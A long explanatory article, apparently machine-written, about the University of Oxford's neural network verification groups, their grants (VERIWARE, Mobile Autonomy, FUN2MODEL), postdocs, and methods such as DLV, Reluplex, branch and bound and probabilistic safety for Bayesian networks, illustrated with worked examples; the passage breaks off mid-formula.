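# Oxford's neural network verification groups: their funding, partners and alumni

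## What is neural network verification, and which Oxford groups do it?

Neural network verification uses computation to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. The property might be that an image classifier still recognises a stop sign when a few pixels change, or that a collision-avoidance network never steers an aircraft towards another aircraft. Researchers in the University of Oxford's Computer Science and Engineering Science departments have worked on such proofs since 2016, many in fixed-term posts funded by research grants.

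### Networks, adversarial examples and robustness

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes another list, such as a score for each class of object the photograph might show. The class with the highest score is the network's decision. The computation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights from examples. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that even a small network for reading handwritten digits has over 60,000 weights.

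Nobody can tell from 60,000 numbers what the network will do with a new input, and its answers are sometimes strange. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues show pictures of cars that a highly trained network classified correctly, beside barely altered copies that it classified as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) show a dashboard camera image in which turning one pixel green changes a network's classification of a traffic light from red to green. They acknowledge that the case is artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs.

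Local robustness is the absence of adversarial examples near one particular input. For a network f, an input x and a distance ε, it requires that

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the predicted class of x′ is the same as that of x.

The double bars stand for a way of measuring distance. The maximum norm lets every pixel change by up to ε at once, whereas the Manhattan norm limits the total change across all pixels to ε. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition also requires the unchanged class to be correct, because a network can consistently give the wrong answer. The maximal safe radius is their term for the largest ε for which the decision holds. The property is "local" because a proof about one photograph covers only that photograph's neighbourhood.

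Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that full correctness is out of reach for tasks such as recognising a cat, because nobody can define them mathematically. If anyone could, there would be little need to train a network. Researchers therefore choose properties that they can write down, in the general form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that set". Local robustness is the most studied because it needs almost no knowledge of the task. Other properties depend on the application. In Albarghouthi's aircraft example, the network should turn the aircraft right whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

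### Proof and testing

The usual way to evaluate a neural network is to run it on many examples held back from training and count the errors. This tests only a sample of the possible inputs, whereas a verifier reasons about the whole set at once. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Even tiny changes to an image can produce too many inputs to test individually. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 grey image can stay as it is or move one step lighter or darker, there are 3 to the power 784 possible images, a number with 375 digits.

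A verifier can return three answers: the property holds, the property fails (ideally with an input that breaks it), or unknown. A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a failure that does not exist. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveyed methods that were all sound, but only some were complete, because approximations that save time can leave a true property undecided.

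Researchers in the field treat unsoundness as a much worse fault than incompleteness. The annual competition for verification tools awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown" or a timeout, but deducts 150 for an incorrect answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Not penalising timeouts matters because a tool that is complete in theory can still fail to finish.

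### A worked example

Take a network with one input, one output and two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose x is a sensor reading, and a device sounds an alarm whenever f(x) exceeds 0.2. The sensor reads 1.0 but may be off by up to 0.1. At 1.0 the output is 0, so the alarm is silent. Local robustness means that the alarm stays silent for every reading from 0.9 to 1.1, that is, f(x) ≤ 0.2 on that interval.

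Interval arithmetic, the check that needs the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper limit for each operation in the network in turn. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Both quantities are positive, so the ReLUs don't change them. Subtracting the smallest possible ReLU(x) from the largest possible ReLU(2x − 1) gives 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, and subtracting the largest from the smallest gives 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3. The output therefore lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Since 0.3 is above the threshold, the verifier must return "unknown".

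The property is still true. Both ReLUs pass their inputs through, so f(x) = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, which runs from −0.1 to 0.1. The computed range is three times too wide because it combines values that never occur together. For example, it pairs ReLU(2x − 1) = 1.2, which occurs only when x is 1.1, with ReLU(x) = 0.9, which occurs only when x is 0.9. Splitting the interval at 1.0 reduces this error.

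| Inputs | ReLU(2x − 1) | ReLU(x) | Computed range of f | True range of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 |

The output cannot exceed 0.2 on either half, and the two halves cover every reading, so the property is proved. This method, called branch and bound, computes limits on the output for a region. It discards the region if the limits show whether the property holds there, and otherwise splits it and repeats the process on the pieces. It also evaluates the network at individual points to look for counterexamples. If the threshold had been 0.05, trying x = 1.1 would have given 0.1 and ended the search. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes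 branching as the way to make an incomplete method such as interval arithmetic complete.

There is a catch at the boundary. The property f(x) ≤ 0.1 is also true, but cutting up the input will never prove it with interval arithmetic: on a last sliver of width δ, the computed upper limit is 0.1 + δ, however thin the sliver. Splitting on the ReLUs avoids this. A ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, and a verifier can take the two cases separately. Bunel and colleagues use a small network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and the output

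y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

The claim to prove is that y always exceeds −5. Interval arithmetic lets each ReLU reach 4, so y might be as low as −8. But if x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, the ReLU of −x₁ − x₂ is zero, and if x₁ + x₂ is negative, the ReLU of x₁ + x₂ is zero. In both cases y is at least −4, so the claim holds. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU in a network, the remaining problem is linear, and standard solvers can solve it exactly. The procedure always ends because a network has finitely many ReLUs, though the number of cases can double with each one.

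Better limits reduce the need for splitting. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe bound propagation methods that carry linear functions of the input through the network instead of plain numbers. On the alarm network, such a method gets x − 1 without splitting, because it has to approximate only those ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition and comes from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines this kind of bound propagation with branch and bound.

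The property f(x) ≤ 0.05 is false, but it holds for every reading up to 1.05, which is three quarters of the interval. For some purposes, that fraction is more useful than a plain yes or no. If the readings follow a known probability distribution, we can instead calculate the probability that the property holds. Probabilistic verification means computing or bounding the probability that a system satisfies a property, and two of the Oxford groups worked on it before they turned to neural networks.

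### The Oxford groups

Marta Kwiatkowska is Professor of Computing Systems in the Department of Computer Science and a part-time professor at the Polish Academy of Sciences. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS*, she led the development of PRISM, a program that checks models of systems with random behaviour, such as wireless protocols. Her group produced the 2016 paper on car images and much of the later Oxford work on robustness. The European Research Council's FUN2MODEL grant funded a good part of that later work.

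Dave Parker created PRISM as part of his doctorate with Kwiatkowska and now leads its development. He moved to Oxford from a chair at the University of Birmingham and is Professor of Computer Science and deputy head of department for research, according to the department's page *David Parker*. In this line of work, neural networks are mainly components that make decisions inside a larger system. For example, PRISM's *Publications* include Edoardo Bacci's 2022 Birmingham thesis, which uses software built on PRISM to verify agents that learn by trial and error.

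Alessandro Abate leads the Oxford Control and Verification group, OXCAV, in the same department. Its members use verification and control theory to study systems that change over time, such as smart energy networks and autonomous machines. They derive some of their models from physical first principles and others from data.

Daniel Kroening's group is no longer active at Oxford. He was a professor in the department from 2008 to 2020, according to Magdalen College's *Professor Daniel Kroening*. In 2018, he and Kwiatkowska's team published a method for generating test inputs for neural networks. He is now a senior principal applied scientist at Amazon, where he works on the correctness of a compiler for training and running AI models, according to Researchr's *Daniel Kroening*.

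The branch-and-bound work came from Engineering Science. M. Pawan Kumar, Philip Torr and their colleagues showed that several existing verifiers were special cases of branch and bound, then combined the best parts and designed a new rule for choosing which ReLU to split. The resulting method was in some cases almost a hundred times faster than earlier ones. *Fast and Complete* (2020), a paper on speeding up verification with parallel hardware, describes the approach as widely adopted and credits them. Torr still leads the Torr Vision Group, which began in computer vision and now works on AI safety and AI for science.

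Kumar's current position is less clear. An undated ELLIS Oxford page, *M. Pawan Kumar*, lists him as an associate professor in Engineering Science. He also co-authored two Google DeepMind papers on AI systems that write and improve programs, FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025). *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites both. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, who co-authored the Oxford branch-and-bound paper, also worked on both. These collaborations suggest that Kumar moved to DeepMind but don't confirm it.

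### How a grant becomes a job

A British research group has few permanent members. A principal investigator, an academic with a permanent university post, leads the group, applies for grants and is responsible for how the money is spent. The grant pays for postdocs, who have a doctorate and work on fixed-term contracts, and often for doctoral students, whom Oxford calls DPhil students. The postdocs' jobs end when the grant does, unless the investigator has won another.

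Kwiatkowska's group is a clear example of this arrangement. A University of Oxford list from about 2021 has one principal investigator, four postdocs, nine DPhil students and one administrator. It gives each postdoc's project and end date. Three of the four were on FUN2MODEL, and the fourth was on a project funded by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. These dates sometimes changed. Gabriel Santos and Andrea Patane were both due to stay until 2023, but a later list, the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska*, has Patane's post ending in 2021 and Santos's in 2025.

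Students' funding comes from more sources. The earlier list links only three of the nine DPhil students to FUN2MODEL, and according to the later one, the grant partially supported two others. A studentship can also be jointly funded from the start. PRISM (2013) advertised one at Birmingham, under Parker and a colleague, with part of the money coming from a European Union project and part from the university. OXCAV's *Current and Former Members* lists several students in a doctoral training centre in autonomous machines, one student with a university scholarship, and two postdocs on projects named after public funders.

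The Torr Vision Group (2025) advertised an eighteen-month post, funded by Toyota Motor Europe, for research on the safety of systems made up of several AI agents. The University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Machine Learning* (2026) advertised a one-year post in the same group at £39,424 to £47,779.

A postdoc's research can also differ from what the grant's title suggests. In February 2015 the PRISM website announced three postdoctoral posts on a five-year grant called "Mobile Robotics: Enabling a Pervasive Technology of the Future". Xiaowei Huang, first author on the 2016 paper on car images, held a post on that grant from 2015 to 2017.

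## How did a robotics grant come to fund the first Oxford work on verifying neural networks?

Marta Kwiatkowska's group worked on probabilistic model checking before it turned to neural networks. In this method, a researcher describes a system as a set of states, with a probability for each move between them, and a program computes how likely the system is to behave as required. Suppose a pollution sensor makes up to three attempts to send an alarm by radio, and each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing. The probability that the alarm never arrives is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The model checker PRISM calculates such probabilities for models with far too many paths to multiply out by hand.

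The European Research Council supported this work through VERIWARE, an Advanced Grant, which usually funds one established researcher and a team for five years. The University of Oxford's *VERIWARE* lists the project as running from 1 May 2010 to 30 April 2016. Oxford received €2,060,360, according to the European Union's project record, CORDIS's *From Software Verification to Everyware Verification*. "Everyware" is Adam Greenfield's word for computers that disappear into everyday objects. The group extended PRISM to systems whose parts compete or cooperate, and checked pacemaker software against models of individual hearts. The project used machine learning only to compute controllers for larger systems. But in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the team worried about bugs in self-driving software, pointed to a recent incident with Tesla's Autopilot, and named Mobile Autonomy as one of two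 projects continuing the research.

### The robotics grant

"Mobile Autonomy: Enabling a Pervasive Technology of the Future" was a programme grant, a large, flexible award by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) to a team working on several linked themes. Paul Newman of Engineering Science led it, with co-investigators Ingmar Posner, from the same department, and Niki Trigoni and Kwiatkowska, from Computer Science. Some Oxford pages call the grant "Mobile Robotics", the name used in the postdoc announcement of February 2015, but the reference number, EP/M019918/1, is the same. The grant was worth £4,991,610, according to *Oxbotica*, a REF 2021 case study about the driverless-vehicle company that Newman and Posner founded. The grant's partners included Nissan, Network Rail and BP, as The Engineer's *UK research aims for pervasive mobile robotics* reported.

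The investigators wanted ground robots cheap, durable and safe enough for wide use in transport, warehouses, farming and other industries. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mobile Autonomy* describes a plan to organise much of the work around "flagships", each tied to a physical robot such as a self-driving car.

Kwiatkowska's expertise fitted a theme titled "Safety, Trust and Integrity". According to the University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant*, the theme would produce a framework for checking that robots met their design objectives, from safety and trust to energy efficiency. Its models would be quantitative, so they could express probabilities and amounts as well as yes-or-no requirements. The eventual aim was software that is correct by construction. An engineer would write down the requirement and an algorithm would generate a controller that meets it, instead of the engineer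 writing a controller and then looking for faults. For a delivery robot, the requirement might be to reach the charging point without entering a stairwell, with probability at least 0.99.

Such a guarantee holds only if the model of the robot is accurate. If the robot in the model always recognises a stairwell, but the real robot's camera software sometimes fails to, the proof doesn't apply to the real robot. Researchers were increasingly using neural networks to build that kind of software.

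### The turn to neural networks

The description of the safety theme doesn't mention neural networks, but the same page lists several papers about them. DeepVO and VINet, both from 2017, use deep networks to estimate a robot's motion from its camera images. Sen Wang wrote both with Trigoni and others, and is also the third author of *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. So people on the same grant were building the kind of component that Kwiatkowska's group began to verify.

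Kwiatkowska gave her reasons in an article for her department. Engineers had proposed using neural networks to steer cars, find the road in an image and recognise traffic signs, but nobody yet understood why the networks performed so well, and adversarial examples could fool them. On her Oxford research page, she lists neural network verification under safety and trust for mobile robots.

The neural network work looks more like a change of direction in 2016, during the Mobile Autonomy grant, than part of the grant's original plan. In early October that year, according to a University of Oxford list of her talks, Kwiatkowska lectured at the Simons Institute on model checking and strategy synthesis for mobile autonomy. The first version of the neural network paper appeared the same month. In a footnote, Huang and colleagues credit the Mobile Autonomy grant and add that Kwiatkowska did part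 of the work while visiting the Simons Institute. They don't credit VERIWARE, which had ended in April. In July 2017 Kwiatkowska gave a keynote on neural networks at Computer Aided Verification (CAV), the conference that published the paper.

The authors cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, but only to support the remark that AI safety is an important problem. Their technical work drew on research on adversarial examples, and they thank Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, two leading researchers on that subject, for discussions.

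A University of Oxford list of Kwiatkowska's group connects five postdocs with the robotics grant:

| Postdoc | Funding on the list | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaowei Huang | Mobile Robotics and VERIWARE | 2015–17 |
| Maria Svorenova | Mobile Robotics and VERIWARE | 2015–17 |
| Morteza Lahijanian | "in association with" Mobile Robotics and VERIWARE | 2015–18 |
| Wenjie Ruan | Mobile Robotics | 2017–19 |
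| Agnieszka Zbrzezny | "in association with" Mobile Robotics | 2019–20 |

The list doesn't show how the two grants split the cost of the first three posts. VERIWARE ended in April 2016, so the robotics grant presumably covered most of the cost after that. "In association with" may also mean some of the money came from elsewhere.

Not all five worked on neural networks. In her September 2018 talk, *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, Kwiatkowska named Huang and Ruan among her collaborators but none of the other three. Ruan's University of Oxford page, *Wenjie Ruan*, lists deep learning verification first among his interests, although the publications there are mostly about uses of sensors, such as locating people with radio tags. He and Huang later led verification groups at other universities. Min Wu, the 2016 paper's fourth author, was a DPhil student from 2015 to 2020, and the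 list names no funder for her.

### Turning an infinite region into a finite search

One way to verify a neural network is to write the whole network as a single logical formula and give it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values make a formula with arithmetic true. Until about 2017 this worked only for toy networks of fewer than ten neurons, according to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018). Huang and colleagues instead built DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a tool that searched for adversarial examples one layer at a time and used the SMT solver Z3 to connect the layers.

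DLV takes a trained network and one input, and can start at the input itself or at a hidden layer, one between the input and the output. In that layer it selects the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average, because changing these seems most likely to change the network's decision. Each selected neuron p, with value a, may vary over

[a − ms, a + ms],

where s is the size of a step and m the number of steps in each direction. The other neurons keep their values. Together these ranges form the region to search. It contains infinitely many points, so DLV explores it with a finite set of manipulations, each of which moves one or more of the selected neurons up or down by one step. Two neurons give eight manipulations, and d neurons give 3ᵈ − 1.

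DLV applies one manipulation after another until it leaves the region, and checks the network's decision at each point. If the decision changes at a point in a hidden layer, DLV uses the solver to work backwards through the layers and look for an input that produces that point. It discards the point if no such input exists.

If the decision never changes, DLV moves one layer deeper. Z3 finds a region there that covers the previous one, and adjusts the step size so that a chain of new manipulations can reproduce each old one. DLV repeats the search layer by layer until it finds an adversarial example or reaches the output layer. Huang and colleagues proved that, if the regions and manipulations meet these conditions exactly, safety against the manipulations in a deeper layer implies safety against those in the layer before it.

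All of this checks separate points, and a wrong decision could lie between them. Take the sensor from the earlier alarm example, with readings from 0.9 to 1.1, but a different network:

g(x) = ReLU(x − 1.04) − 2 ReLU(x − 1.05) + ReLU(x − 1.06).

Its output is zero except for a spike between 1.04 and 1.06, which reaches 0.01 at 1.05. Suppose the alarm now sounds when the output exceeds 0.005. A search in steps of 0.1 tests 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, where the output is zero, so it misses the false alarm at 1.05 that a search in steps of 0.05 would find.

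Huang and colleagues therefore call a manipulation minimal if no finer manipulation passes through a point where the decision differs from the decisions at both ends. The step from 1.0 to 1.1 is not minimal, because the alarm is silent at both readings but sounds at 1.05. If every manipulation is minimal, the search is exhaustive, and finding no adversarial example proves that the region contains none.

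They acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. Their defence is that digital images are discrete. Each colour channel of a pixel has 256 possible levels, so a search that moves one level at a time would miss nothing, given enough time. But this defence is much weaker for hidden layers, where values are real numbers with no smallest step, and most of the paper's experiments begin in a hidden layer.

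Two further shortcuts make the tool usable. Requiring the steps in neighbouring layers to match exactly made them so small that the search took too long, so the team accepted an approximate match. They also divided the selected neurons into small groups, called features, and assumed that the groups act independently. With 150 neurons in groups of five, that replaces a problem of size 2 to the power 150 with 30 problems of size 32, but the search could miss an adversarial example that depends on several groups together.

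### What DLV found

The first experiment shows that a network can be safe against a set of manipulations without being safe in the whole region. Huang and colleagues trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to decide whether a point lies above or below a curve. They took the point (3.59, 1.11) and allowed each coordinate to change by up to 1. The network's decision changes within that square, but none of the eight manipulations in the input layer reached a point where it did, so the network counted as safe at that stage. The finer manipulations in the first hidden layer then changed the decision.

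The other experiments used image classifiers. The team ran them all on a MacBook Pro with 8 GB of memory.

| Images | Network's parameters | Neurons DLV could change | Time to find an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: handwritten digits | 600,810 | 150 of 21,632 | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10: small colour photographs, 10 classes | 1,250,858 | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
| GTSRB: German traffic signs, 43 classes | – | 1,000 | seconds to about 20 minutes |
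| ImageNet: photographs, 1,000 classes | 138,357,544 | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | – |

DLV took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30. It took seconds to alter a speed limit sign of 80 so that the network classified it as 30, with 99% confidence. On ImageNet, DLV made a network classify a street sign as a bird house by changing 6,346 neurons in the second layer.

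The positive results are harder to interpret. DLV classed another street sign as safe against changes to 20,000 neurons, but these were only 0.6% of the layer. It could change each neuron by only one step of size 1, so it never tested intermediate changes such as 0.5. For handwritten digits, the team reports checking every layer and finding the network safe only when DLV could change at most 40 neurons.

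They also used 500 images of digits to compare DLV with two attacks, which are programs that look for adversarial examples but are not guaranteed to find them. The fast gradient sign method changes all the pixels at once, in the direction that increases the network's error. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm changes only the most influential pixels. At their best settings, the fast gradient method succeeded on 97.2% of the images, DLV on 98% and the saliency method on 99%. The saliency method also needed much smaller changes than DLV. When DLV could change only 75 neurons, it found adversarial examples for 52.3% of the images. Since it found them for more images at other settings, a failed search did not mean that an image was safe.

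The blog post *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* (November 2016) called the paper a big step beyond earlier work by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella because it could handle much larger and deeper networks. That was a fair assessment of the field, but the method scaled well only when searching for counterexamples. Huang and colleagues say in their conclusion that verification takes time exponential in the number of features and is computationally prohibitive for larger images.

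### Reluplex

A Stanford team took a different approach in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), published at the same conference. *Reluplex* treated the network as a whole and covered every real-valued input in the region, but only for networks far smaller than Oxford's image classifiers.

They started from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first doesn't require them to be consistent. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, looks for a ReLU whose input and output are inconsistent, and corrects one of the two. If this breaks a linear constraint, Reluplex repairs that too. To prove a property, a user asks for an input that violates it.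 If Reluplex shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

One of the paper's examples is a network with two ReLUs that returns its input unchanged when the input is between 0 and 1. Reluplex searches for an input in that range that gives an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. Because the output is the sum of the two ReLUs' outputs, Reluplex then sets the first ReLU's output to 0.5. It raises that ReLU's input from zero to 0.5 to match, which forces the network's input to 0.5 and the second ReLU's input to −0.5. The second ReLU's output is already zero, which is correct for a negative input, so the search ends.

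Reluplex splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when repeated corrections fail. This can avoid checking every combination of states, of which 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰. In the experiments, Reluplex split a ReLU after correcting it five times, and splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks took up less than 3 MB and were a possible replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and was used to choose between "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn.

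One property was that a network should never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 relevant networks in just under eight hours altogether. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. It also found an input for which one network's output differed from the lookup table. This confirmed a fault that simulations had suggested, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The team also proved local robustness around several inputs, with the slowest proof taking about four hours.

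General-purpose solvers did far worse than Reluplex. Z3 solved none of eight simple properties of two of these networks, with a four-hour limit for each, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues, who relied on Z3, didn't give it a whole network at once.

Katz and colleagues also showed that no clever algorithm is likely to be fast on every network. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

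1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine many such units to represent any problem in 3-SAT, which asks whether a long list of three-way "or" conditions can all be true together. Verifying ReLU networks is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT. The team proved that it is NP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast.

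The two teams criticised each other's work in print. Katz and colleagues objected that the Oxford method can call a region "safe" only by assuming that a finite set of points represents the infinite region. Huang and colleagues replied that Reluplex handled only ReLUs, and that encoding a whole network might never scale, because their own network for handwritten digits had 630,016 ReLUs rather than 300. They also doubted that covering the continuous region brought much benefit.

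The objections about scale and coverage were both right, but the gap in coverage matters more for a verifier because it made DLV, as the team ran it, unsound for a continuous region. Reluplex was sound in principle, but its implementation used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

### What replaced them

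Oxford researchers soon addressed the gaps between test points. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits later papers led by Matthew Wicker and Min Wu with showing that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee minimal manipulations. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function's output can change with its input. The spike in g has a slope of 1, so the output can rise by at most 0.005 within 0.005 of a tested reading. If tests 0.01 apart all give zero, the output cannot exceed the alarm threshold anywhere between them. Wicker, Wu and their colleagues also used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many paths and concentrates on the promising ones, to reduce the computation the search needed. Some experiments in the 2017 paper had already used this method.

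Researchers also continued to build on Reluplex. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* proposed developing faster specialised solvers and designing networks to be easier to verify. In November 2026, *Conv-Reluplex* applied the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

The main line of research instead led to tools such as α,β-CROWN through the branch-and-bound work of Bunel and colleagues, who classed Reluplex as a special case of their approach. Like Reluplex, these tools cover the continuous region, but they settle much of it by computing bounds on the output, without solving for exact values at every ReLU.

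## What did the FUN2MODEL grant pay for, and what did it produce?

FUN2MODEL was Marta Kwiatkowska's second ERC Advanced Grant, after VERIWARE. The name is short for "From FUNction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning". The project started on 1 October 2019 under grant agreement 834115, with €2,417,890 from the European Union. Oxford's share was €2,301,594 and the University of Birmingham's was €116,296, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *FUN2MODEL*, a page that republishes EU data. Dave Parker, who was still at Birmingham, joined as an external collaborator. The grant was about average in size for its round, in which the ERC made 222 awards worth €540 million in total, according to the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska has been awarded a five year 2.4m euro ERC Advanced Grant*. Another Oxford page, *Projects*, gives the amount as £2.4 million,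 evidently a mistake for euros.

The project was originally due to end on 30 September 2024. But the University of Oxford's *Research Associate on project Fun2Model* (2023), a job advertisement from July of that year, offered a contract until 30 September 2025, and a second advertisement with the same title (2024) offered up to two more posts with the same end date. These contracts imply a one-year extension, but the republished EU data dates from too early in the project to confirm it. The pandemic, which began five months after the project started, may be the reason for the extension.

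### Posts and people

*Postdoc positions on ERC project fun2model in 'strong' AI/verification at Oxford* (Kwiatkowska, 2019) advertised three postdoctoral posts and two studentships in June 2019. The senior postdoc would lead the work on verification methods and multi-agent systems, for £40,792 to £48,677 a year. The other two postdocs would work on guarantees for neural networks and an algebraic theory of machine learning components, for £32,236 to £39,609. The students would study fairness in multi-agent systems and causal reasoning about blame. Each would receive at least £15,600 a year for three and a half years, plus fees at the home rate, a laptop and conference travel.

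The University of Oxford list of the group's members has nine FUN2MODEL postdocs:

| Postdoc | Years | Main subject in the project's publications |
|---|---|---|
| Luca Laurenti | 2019–21 | Bayesian neural networks |
| Andrea Patane | 2020–21 | Bayesian neural networks, Gaussian processes |
| Gabriel Santos | 2020–25 | Games |
| Matthew Wicker | 2021–22 | Bayesian neural networks |
| Rui Yan | 2021–24 | Games with neural networks as sensors |
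| Pian Yu | 2022–24 | Robot planning and human trust |
| Xiyue Zhang | 2022–24 | Neural network verification |
| Radek Piórkowski | 2024–25 | – |
| Rajarshi Roy | 2024–25 | Learning specifications from data |

Most of the nine people who filled the three posts stayed only a year or two. Their terms, counted from start year to end year, add up to about 18 years of work, the same as three posts filled for six years. The group also recruited in waves, so numbers varied. The University of Oxford's *Job description and selection criteria*, for a post starting in October 2023, names four researchers working at the same time, alongside Parker and Gethin Norman as senior researchers.

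The research only partly followed the advertised topics. Several postdocs worked on guarantees for neural networks and others on multi-agent systems, but none of the nine had an algebraic theory of components as a main subject. Benjie Wang began working on causal reasoning as a student in 2019. Oxford had to advertise the fairness studentship again that November, and Elias Benussi, who joined in 2020, published on fairness in neural networks. The list gives a thesis title for Wang but not for Benussi.

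### From functions to models

The "function-based" systems of the project's title are networks, such as image classifiers, that learn to associate inputs with outputs but don't represent why the association holds. A "model-based" system also represents how the world works, including what other agents believe and want, so it can answer questions about events that never happened. In an example from Kwiatkowska's advertisement, a child steps into the road, and the question is what would have happened if the car had swerved. Even a classifier that recognises children and roads perfectly could not answer this.

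CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the progress report to March 2024, sets out four objectives:

1. Develop methods that guarantee the safety, robustness and fairness of complex decisions based on machine learning, both by checking existing systems and by generating correct ones.
2. Build a framework, based on games, for studying how autonomous agents with beliefs, goals and preferences coordinate.
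3. Build a compositional framework for calculating how systems of such agents behave, so that an analysis of the parts yields an analysis of the whole.
4. Implement the methods in software and try them on case studies of safety, trust, accountability and fairness.

CORDIS's *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents* describes the grant as calling for "a fundamental shift towards Bayesian methods". The group first made that shift in its neural network research.

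### The probability that a Bayesian network is safe

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. The designer chooses a prior distribution, and training updates it to a posterior that favours weights that fit the data. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior gives a slightly different ordinary network. These networks tend to disagree where the data don't determine the answer, so their disagreement is a useful warning that a prediction is uncertain.

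This changes what a verifier has to prove, because some of the possible networks may be safe and others not. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore defined probabilistic safety as

P_safe(T, S) = the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives an output in S for every input in T.

T might be all the images within a small distance of one photograph, and S the outputs that give the correct class. The probability is over the weights only. A network passes only if its output is in S for every input in T, however unlikely the input.

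The smallest possible case has one weight and no ReLUs:

y = wx, where w has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1.

Let T be the readings from 0.9 to 1.1, and call an output safe if it is at most 1.32. The largest reading, 1.1, is the hardest to keep safe, so a weight is safe exactly when 1.1w ≤ 1.32, or w ≤ 1.2. That limit is two standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of a weight below it is about 0.977.

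In a real network, nobody can work out the complete set of safe weights like this. Wicker and colleagues instead look for boxes, which give a range for each weight, and prove that every network in a box is safe. In the example, one such box runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Interval arithmetic on the weight and the input together gives a largest output of 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, so the whole box is safe. About 0.954 of the normal distribution's probability lies in the box, so P_safe is at least 0.954.

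Adding safe boxes improves the bound. The box from 0.7 to 0.8 is also safe and adds 0.021, for a total of about 0.976. The boxes don't overlap, so the sum counts no weight twice. The box from 1.1 to 1.3 fails the check because 1.3 × 1.1 is 1.43. It adds nothing even though half of its weights are safe, so a failed check can make the bound too low but never too high.

With many weights, the calculation is the same. The team approximates the posterior by a normal distribution in which the weights are independent. If weight j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, the probability that it falls between lⱼ and uⱼ is

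Φ((uⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) − Φ((lⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ),

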